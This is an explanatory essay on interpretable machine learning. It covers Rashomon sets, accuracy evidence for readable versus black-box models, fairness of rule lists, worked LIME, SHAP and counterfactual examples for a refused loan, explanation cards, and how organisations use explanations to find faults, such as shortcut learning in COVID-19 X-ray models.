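Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple model. They treat each model as a point, with models that behave alike close together, and assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. For example, a shallower decision tree may give nearly the same predictions as a deep one. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the Rashomon set, it must contain a simple model, because the model at its centre has a simple one within δ. That simple model is also accurate, because it is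 in the Rashomon set. If four balls fit without overlapping, there are at least four models that are both simple and accurate.

The argument fails if complex models have no simple neighbours, or if the set is too small to hold a single ball. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large sets to noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models more likely to learn accidents of the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts therefore choose a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family performs about equally well.

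In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the claim to noisy outcomes such as reoffending. Image recognition has little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks dominate there and in language.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that large language models have made Rudin's advice out of date in many institutions, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli would place a readable probability model between the language model and the decision. That may suit an office that must process free-text applications, but a court that wants a prediction from someone's age and number of prior offences still has the choice Rudin describes.

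Credit data show the promise of a large Rashomon set. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. In a later comparison of seven methods on these data, average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. The readable model was the most accurate, and an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

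These models reach similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an outside agency's risk estimate, the loss rose by 18% for boosted trees (many small trees added together) but by only 1% for the additive model. A reader can see exactly how a readable model reaches a prediction, but an equally good model might have reached it differently.

The Florida data have the same property. Rudin and colleagues show a collection of 1,365 good small decision trees for them, and *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the good rule lists for a dataset. Two equally accurate models can disagree about the same defendant, and a court then can't use accuracy to choose between them. But officials can also search the collection for a model that meets a fairness requirement and lose almost no accuracy.

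### The evidence on accuracy

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), replied that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, but Breiman regarded that as an exception. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes more interpretable models as generally less accurate.

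Tabular foundation models are the newest challenge to Rudin. Developers pretrain these neural networks on large collections of synthetic tables, and users apply them to their own tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the best-known family, TabPFN, as accurate but opaque. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) both compare TabPFN with boosted trees. The table lists their results with the comparisons that include a readable model, newest first. The measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

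| Source | Data | More complex model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, October 2026 | Heart disease | TabPFN-3: 0.901 | Boosted trees (black box): 0.885 |
| Same | Intensive care (eICU) | TabPFN-3: 0.759 | Boosted trees (black box): 0.792 |
| Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026 | Eight datasets | Average of four black boxes: 0.917 | Additive model (readable): 0.900 |
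| *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, May 2026 | 49 datasets | TabPFN: 0.854 | Boosted trees (black box): 0.828 |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2024 | FICO loans | Boosted trees: 0.723 | Additive model (readable): 0.738 |
| Angelino and colleagues, 2017 | Florida defendants | COMPAS: 0.660 | Rule lists (readable): 0.665 |

A tie with boosted trees has often served as evidence that readable models lose no performance, so the TabPFN results are relevant even though boosted trees are also black boxes and the results don't test readable models directly. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points. Where that holds, a readable model that only ties with boosted trees performs worse than a foundation model. But on the eight mostly clinical datasets in the October 2026 study, TabPFN-3 led on four and trailed on four,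 with its largest deficits on two sets of intensive care records.

Selbæk and Hammer offer the most direct recent test. AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome, so they report it for only eight of the 13 datasets: breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, the biodegradability of chemicals, spam, the quality of red wine, and the quality of white wine. None of these concerns criminal justice. They also excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, where a curve can do no more than a straight line. The same criterion would exclude the Florida data in the form CORELS uses.

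The gap between 0.917 and 0.900 means that the black boxes correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features. Unlike the pneumonia model, the additive model had no terms for pairs of features. Adding such terms or using a small tree might have narrowed the gap.

Selbæk and Hammer base their case for black boxes on the predictor they built from SHAP, which scored 0.895. They conclude that someone who keeps the black box and explains it gets the extra accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown. But the SHAP predictor is also a sum of curves, and it is slightly less accurate than the additive model fitted directly to the data. Anyone who wants to decide cases with curves would do better with the additive model. They also concede that an explanation can be informative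 without being comprehensible. A method that spread its content over forty features could score well on their test and be useless in practice.

Two other sources suggest that readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones, but only slightly. Garouani describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that beats older readable models on nearly all its datasets. It equals boosted trees on two of them and falls slightly short on another. Foundation models and readable models may also converge. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step.

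All these tests use a fixed dataset, and Rudin thinks this understates the value of readable models. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the original data. Being able to read the models then helped the team find errors in the records and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy significantly. This is one project, described by a participant, but the asthma rule and the missing heart rates were found in the same way.

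So the evidence supports Rudin's claim that readable models *often* match black boxes, but not the stronger claim that they are never less accurate. Placing a burden of proof on sellers of black boxes fits that evidence better than a ban would. Sellers who can show a gain of 0.017 in AUC could publish it and let a court or hospital decide whether it is worth having.

### A readable rule can still be unjust

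The first of the three rules predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. For a woman of the same age with no record, the list predicts no new charge. Anyone can see that the list treats them differently, but that doesn't make the difference fair.

The lists also reproduce the pattern behind ProPublica's accusation. Like COMPAS, they more often wrongly flag black defendants who don't reoffend, and more often miss white defendants who do. Race isn't an input, and when Angelino and colleagues made it available, none of the optimal lists used it. The difference comes from age and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. If police charge black residents more readily for the same conduct, that would affect both the count of prior offences and the outcome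 the list predicts, which is a new charge rather than a new crime.

The objective also contains a moral choice, and proving a list optimal does not show that the choice is right. The objective counts every error equally, so flagging a harmless person as a risk weighs as much as missing a dangerous one. The Pittsburgh team, by contrast, weighted a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are for prediction only and cannot set policy, partly because the lists don't account for the harm each kind of error does.

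Rudin would probably answer that people can at least dispute a rule they can read. Angelino and colleagues say that it isn't clear whether their lists are fair, but that fairness is "much easier to debate" when a model is transparent. For example, a defence lawyer can object to the use of sex in the rule about young men, and the version with only age and prior offences shows that a court could drop sex and still match COMPAS. ProPublica and its critics couldn't even establish whether COMPAS used race as an input.

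Leonelli defines a decision as contestable when the affected person can examine the reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. The rule list makes the first two easy. Suppose a 30-year-old's file shows four prior offences when the true number is three. Correcting the error changes the prediction, and the lawyer can show this in court without an expert witness. A lawyer who argues that nobody should stay in jail for being 19 has a harder task, because the lawyer is demanding a justification, which has to come from someone with authority over the rules.

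A judge who reads the three rules can also see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider it separately. According to Rudin, COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the charge, and many judges may not know this.

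## A refused loan explained by feature scores and counterfactuals

A lender that keeps using a black-box model has no rule list to show a refused applicant, so it has to explain the refusal after the fact. It can use either feature scores from LIME or SHAP, or a counterfactual. An imaginary applicant can show how these methods work and where they fall short.

Suppose a lender's model scores people on income and debt and approves anyone with at least 35 points. The applicant earns less than average, owes more, and scores 10. The lender can also run the model on made-up people who combine one of the applicant's facts with one average fact:

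| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 40 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Average | 30 | Refuse |
| Average | Applicant's | 40 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 10 | Refuse |

The applicant's debt makes no difference at an average income but takes off 20 points at the applicant's own income. Debt and income interact, as age and cancer did in the pneumonia model.

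### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which has three steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record and have the black box score each one.
2. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the applicant.
3. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a sum with one number per feature.

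In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's score for copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks as D grows.

Suppose that altering a fact means replacing it with the average, and that each replacement halves the weight. The applicant's own record then has a weight of 1, the two mixtures have ½ each, and the average person has ¼. The best fit is

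score ≈ 48.9 − 23.3 × (own income) − 13.3 × (own debt)

where each bracket is 1 for the applicant's own value and 0 for the average. LIME would therefore report −23.3 for income and −13.3 for debt.

This sum gives the applicant about 12 points, while the model gives 10, because a plain sum cannot include the interaction. The numbers also depend on σ. If each replacement cut the weight to a tenth, LIME would report −28.2 and −18.2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful when the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

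LIME did well on a coarser task. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on arbitrary words such as "Posting". Of the training posts containing that word, 99% belonged to the atheism class. The exact weights hardly matter for discovering a flaw like that, but they matter more to a refused applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt or look for better-paid work.

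### SHAP: fair shares of the gap

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that users of LIME have to choose its weights by rule of thumb. SHAP instead uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The score for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

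F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out *i*. The term f(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their average values. The second bracket is the change in score when feature *i* switches from its average to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before *i*. So φᵢ is the average change in score from switching feature *i*, taken over all orders.

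Two features can switch in two orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 → 30, or −10 | 30 → 10, or −20 |
| Debt first | 40 → 10, or −30 | 40 → 40, or 0 |
| Average (SHAP) | −20 | −10 |

The two scores add up to −30, the gap between the applicant and the average person. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's effect or leaves it the same.

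Real credit data are harder. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. It also usually fills in a "missing" fact from many other people's records instead of from one average person's. If the features are correlated, some of the resulting combinations may not match any real person.

The applicant wants to know what to change. An average income would raise the score to 40, and the lender would approve the loan. An average debt would raise it to 30. SHAP attributes a loss of 20 points to low income, and a natural reading is that an average income would raise the score only to 30, still a refusal. By the same reading, an average debt would raise it only to 20. Both estimates are ten points too low because the interaction between income and debt lowers the score by 20 points, and SHAP assigns half of that to each feature, but bringing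 either feature to its average removes all of it.

Reading the scores more carefully would not help, because they don't contain the answer. Another lender's model might give 20 points for the applicant's income with average debt, 30 for the applicant's debt with average income, and again 10 for both. The SHAP scores would still be −20 for income and −10 for debt, but an average income would bring the applicant only to 30, still too low for the loan. The SHAP scores are correct in both cases. They show how much of the 30-point gap is attributed to each feature, not how to close it.

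### Counterfactuals: a change that would have worked

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have changed it. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, without having to understand how the model works internally.

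The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change *v* to the applicant's record x₀ that flips the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x₀ + v) ≠ decision(x₀)

For the imaginary applicant, "with an average income you would have scored 40 and received the loan" is a true counterfactual. It may not describe the smallest change needed, since a smaller rise in income might already bring the score to 35. The lender would have to search for the smallest rise that is enough.

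Finding the "smallest" change also requires a measure of distance, and there is no obvious way to compare £1,000 of income with £1,000 of debt, or either with a year of age. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, but suggest giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. Like the asthma graph, a counterfactual explains only the model, so it does not show that a higher income would make this person more likely to repay.

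### When the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the imaginary applicant but agreed on the signs and on which feature mattered more. Real explanations often conflict more seriously. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had two explanations for the same loan refusal, with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second.

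Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. Two were LIME and a sampling version of SHAP. The other four use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves slightly. One measure of agreement is the fraction of their top *k* features that two explanations share. If two top-five lists have three features in common, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign.

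For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk groups, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, perhaps because more features allow more possible rankings. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both used the same large patches of the image.

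Explanations of the neural networks disagreed at least as much as explanations of logistic regression did. On German Credit, the network also classified fewer of the 200 test applicants correctly, 70% compared with 74% for logistic regression.

The explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the methods measure different things. If a score stays flat for small rises in income and then jumps, the gradient for income is zero while the SHAP value for income may be large, and both are correct. But the lender has to decide which one to send to the applicant, who will probably never see the other.

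The same paper suggests that experts have no good way of deciding. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and nearly another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because the explanation of a faulty model ought to look strange. An analyst who did so might have rejected an explanation in which asthma lowered the risk of death. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

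Measuring is the best of these ideas, but some of the measures are unreliable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether they scored worse on six quality measures. The infidelity measure failed on shuffled explanations, and damaged explanations scored better than intact ones on two others, complexity and sparseness. By the paper's own measure, SHAP did best on real datasets with correlated features, but a simpler averaging method did slightly better when the features were independent.

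*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer able to adjust how much they disagree. The lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement would not show that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree and both mislead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models use features differently. Suppose income and savings rise together, and one such model relies more on income while another relies more on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender swaps one model for the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two features unordered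 avoids that change but makes the ranking incomplete.

All of this assumes the lender is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can build a model for which both methods give misleading explanations. The applicant gets both the decision and the explanation from the lender and has no independent way to check either.

### Why attributions can't settle what to change

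The two imaginary lenders with identical SHAP scores are an example of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case.

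Suppose someone looks only at the SHAP scores and guesses whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed chances of guessing right for models of each kind. The theorem is that, for any rule the person might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both. A rule that guarantees catching 70% of one kind can therefore guarantee catching at most 30% of the other.

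A model whose only feature is income shows why. Its SHAP score is the applicant's score minus the average score, for example 10 − 40 = −30. Near the applicant's income, the curve of score against income could slope up or down. Either way, someone can adjust the curve far from that income until the average is 40 again, which keeps the SHAP score at −30. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution if the family of models is rich enough, as neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

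This is a worst-case result, and a lender's training data might rule out the models that produce it, so the paper's experiments matter at least as much as its theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded whether raising it increased the output, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

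The remedy they propose is to define the question and then query the model. For the imaginary applicant, one extra run with an average income gives the answer, 40. Broader questions need more runs. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ of its present value, where only an effect of at least ε counts and the score can change by at most L per unit. After *n* random queries, the chance of detecting such an effect is

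1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never gives a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 queries find the effect 90% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and an example with ten features takes about 20,000 queries. That is a lot of runs for one applicant, but many credit models are fast enough to make it practical.

### What an explanation rules out

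Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they come from such queries, but they have another. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe it in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by asking what a recipient can rule out after reading an explanation.

The recipient starts with a family of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees. The decision on the applicant eliminates every tree that would have given a different score. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation eliminates those that don't fit it, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain. An explanation is informative if, for some random sample S of other people,

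F_explain allows fewer patterns of predictions on S than F_predict does

and this happens with a probability above zero. The bar is low, because ruling out a single pattern is enough.

SHAP doesn't meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put any person in a region of their own, so it can give the other people in the sample any scores at all and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant. Limiting the depth changes this. For example, a tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight end points and can't fit every pattern of scores, so the SHAP values exclude some patterns.

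SHAP also fails for additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. On an additive model, SHAP recovers the height of each curve exactly, but only at the applicant's own values, and a jagged curve could have any height one pound away. More explanations don't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

How much an applicant learns from a counterfactual depends on whether it gives the smallest change that would have led to approval. If it does, the applicant learns that any smaller change would still have led to a refusal, which is informative whatever the model. But practical software searches by rules of thumb and can't guarantee that it has found the smallest change. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual shows only the decision for one hypothetical applicant, and the model could treat everyone else differently.

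A limit on how fast the score can change would help here too. Suppose the lender adds that the counterfactual scores 40 and that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than one point. With a pass mark of 35, anyone with the same debt and an income within £5,000 of the counterfactual must also pass.

Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations can be informative only when the model is simple enough and the recipient knows that it is. This supports Rudin's objection to post-hoc methods, but it doesn't prove that lenders need readable models. A model whose score changes slowly counts as simple here, even if it combines 500 features and nobody can follow it. Their definition of informative is also strict, because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. A real lender's model comes from a particular training program and may be far less erratic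 than the worst tree in the family. They leave reasoning from probabilities to future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for someone exploring data or debugging code.

An applicant is in a different position from a developer, who can test a hint by running the model again.

### Explanation cards

If what's missing is knowledge about the model, the lender can supply it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating what the recipient can and can't conclude from it.

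In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, increase her income to $55,000, and apply again at 34. But the bank's counterfactual describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000 in the account. When she reapplies, her age and income will both differ from those in the counterfactual.

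Her plan assumes monotonicity and stability. Monotonicity means that if $14,000 is enough, then so is $15,000, and a higher income does no harm. Stability means that the advice still holds after moderate changes in her other details, such as turning 34. Formally, a counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which the model approves everyone. Her plan would be safe if such a box covered ages 32 to 34, incomes from $50,000 to $55,000 and balances around $14,000.

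A model such as a random forest can violate both assumptions. She might also suppose that people like her would get the same advice, which is a stability condition on her starting point. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of these kinds of stability. Monotonicity alone doesn't make up for the lack of both.

Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on old German loan records, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). It tells a refused applicant the following:

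- The reason for the refusal is a lack of savings, and a savings account with 100 DM would secure the loan.
- This holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other credits make no difference.
- A change in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

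This is a clear improvement on a bare counterfactual. Without the card, an applicant who opened both kinds of account might have lost the loan without knowing why. The card also meets the first half of Lipton's standard for contestable explanations, because it makes claims that could turn out to be false. It would be wrong if the applicant saved 120 DM, opened no checking account, changed nothing else and the same model still refused the loan.

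Günther and colleagues also designed a SHAP card for a doctor checking a model's heart disease prediction. In one example, the SHAP values for age rise from younger to older patients, so the doctor might think the model gives older patients a higher risk. Yet when they raise one patient's age and keep everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls, because the SHAP values of other features change too. The card therefore shows the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age varies, across the 50 most similar patients. If these limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP plot as the effect of age. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy, this uses repeated runs of the model. The doctor can see from the limits alone how much the prediction changes with age, and it is not obvious what the SHAP values add.

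A card doesn't fix an erratic model. If the region in which the advice holds is tiny, the applicant learns that the advice is fragile, which is useful to know but gives her nothing to act on. The sample card also comes from an easy case, because a lender can read such regions directly from the branches of a single decision tree. With a large forest or a neural network, the lender would have to search for them, and testing a few thousand made-up applicants would not guarantee that everyone in the region gets a loan.

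The applicant also has to trust the lender. A lender willing to build a model that misleads SHAP could print a false card, and she could discover this only by following its advice and being refused again. Even an accurate card describes the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time she has saved for two years. There is no evidence yet that cards prevent misunderstandings, because Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

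Above all, a card does not justify the decision. The German applicant learns that opening a checking account could lose them the loan, but not why a lender should count it against them. A card for the imaginary applicant could show that an average income would be enough and an average debt would not, but it would not justify lowering a low earner's score by 20 points for a debt that leaves an average earner's score unchanged.

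## How organisations use explanations to find faults in models

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. It found that the people reading SHAP charts were usually engineers checking a model for faults. Refused loan applicants seldom see such charts. The study provided practical evidence for the comparison between IML and debugging.

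### What fifty practitioners reported

The first interviews were with about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". They also wanted reasons to give customers, support for the internal audits that financial firms must run, and a warning when incoming data drifted away from the training data.

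In the second set of interviews, about thirty people from some twenty organisations said what they had deployed. Feature attribution was the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers and data scientists were the main users, typically to check a model before release. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators came second. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, three served expert staff, and none served the people the model was used to assess. Nobody reported deploying global explanations, although some interviewees had studied them in research.

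One organisation worked with lenders on credit risk. Before a lender launched a model, its risk analysts used Shapley values to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Customer support staff could also use these values in statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but borrowers did not see the explanations directly. Such a statement would have helped borrowers little because they cannot change their age.

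Another organisation analysed video of drivers' faces. Heat maps showed its engineers that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. But the engineers could only read the maps for one video at a time, and they had 100 million frames. Averaging the maps produced nothing meaningful. To detect drowsiness, they trained separate networks to spot signs such as yawns and closed eyes, then combined their outputs in a simple model so that they could see which signs had led to each prediction.

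The organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to affected people:

- Explanations often conflicted with expert knowledge, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Some organisations therefore wanted an expert to check each explanation first.
- Some methods were too slow. One organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their insurance premium. The calculation took too long, and many of the customers it returned were outliers who influenced everybody's premium.
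- Software had trouble finding counterfactuals that were realistic.
- An explanation can leak information about the model or the people in its training data.
- Many organisations had no clear idea of what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

The first reason matters less to engineers, who can test a doubtful explanation against the model. Most of the organisations in the second set belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. About half were academic or non-profit bodies, so ordinary companies may have been doing less with explanations.

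### Practice since 2020

Explanation tools have since become easier to get, but there is little sign that affected people now routinely receive explanations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that companies now use toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI more widely, and practitioners are beginning to involve end users and outside experts. But many of the tools do not fit the particular product or stage of work, and staff often lack training. The evidence is also largely self-reported. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, while only three observed practitioners on the job and only two ran controlled experiments.

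In some workplaces, even engineers make little use of explanation methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the systems that recommend articles. No organisation explicitly reported using an explanation algorithm for any purpose, though one product manager thought the engineers "probably use everything", so some use may have gone unreported. Most debugging was manual. Engineers picked a few users and checked their recommendations, or compared a user with others who had similar reading habits.

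Three of the organisations had dashboards for monitoring the recommender and discussing it with editors. At one organisation, editors objected when the system linked a report of arson at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. They could see this fault in the output, so they didn't need feature attribution to find it.

Several interviewees doubted that readers wanted explanations. One engineer recalled only one enquiry, from a student, in the recommender's first year. Others worried about complaints or saw no commercial benefit. We can infer little about lending from these answers, because a refused borrower has far more reason to ask questions than someone who dislikes a suggested article. But they do show that debugging with IML is less widespread than the interviews from 2020 might suggest.

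Some people avoid post-hoc methods. Of 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 18 used inherently interpretable models. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in industry.

### X-ray models that relied on hospital markings

In 2020, several research groups announced neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they had learned. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 others came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the disease. Researchers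 call such a misleading pattern a shortcut or a spurious correlation.

The investigation had four steps:

1. The team tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance.
2. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows and the edges of the image.
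3. The team trained other networks to redraw a negative X-ray so that it resembled a positive one, and the reverse. The redrawn images had altered lungs, but many had also gained or lost markers.
4. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

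The last step, the swap, is the most convincing because it tests the explanation against the model. The Spanish X-rays had shown only that something was wrong, whereas the swap confirmed the fault that the saliency maps had suggested.

A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at a hospital whose X-rays they were not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a clue and still do well at the second one. They therefore argue that developers should examine a medical model with explanation methods before anyone uses it on patients.

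They had some help in finding the markers, because the drop in accuracy had alerted them and earlier research had already linked markings on X-rays to misleading predictions. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

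Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for Mount Sinai and the NIH, and heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray. The team had to look through the images to learn that the emergency department's scanners stored them in inverted colours.

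A heat map alone is weaker evidence than DeGrave and colleagues' swap. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heat maps that highlighted diseased areas but also heart-monitor wires and annotations. It describes the wires and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

### Tests with planted faults

A single success does not show how often explanations find faults, so researchers need to test them on models whose faults they already know. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested up to fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP.

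| Fault | How the team planted it | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo | The maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels on 10% of training images | The maps looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged network | Reset its layers to random values, starting at the top | Maps from one family of methods hardly changed when the upper layers were reset |
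| Unfamiliar images | Showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects | Many maps looked normal, although they ranked the pixels differently |

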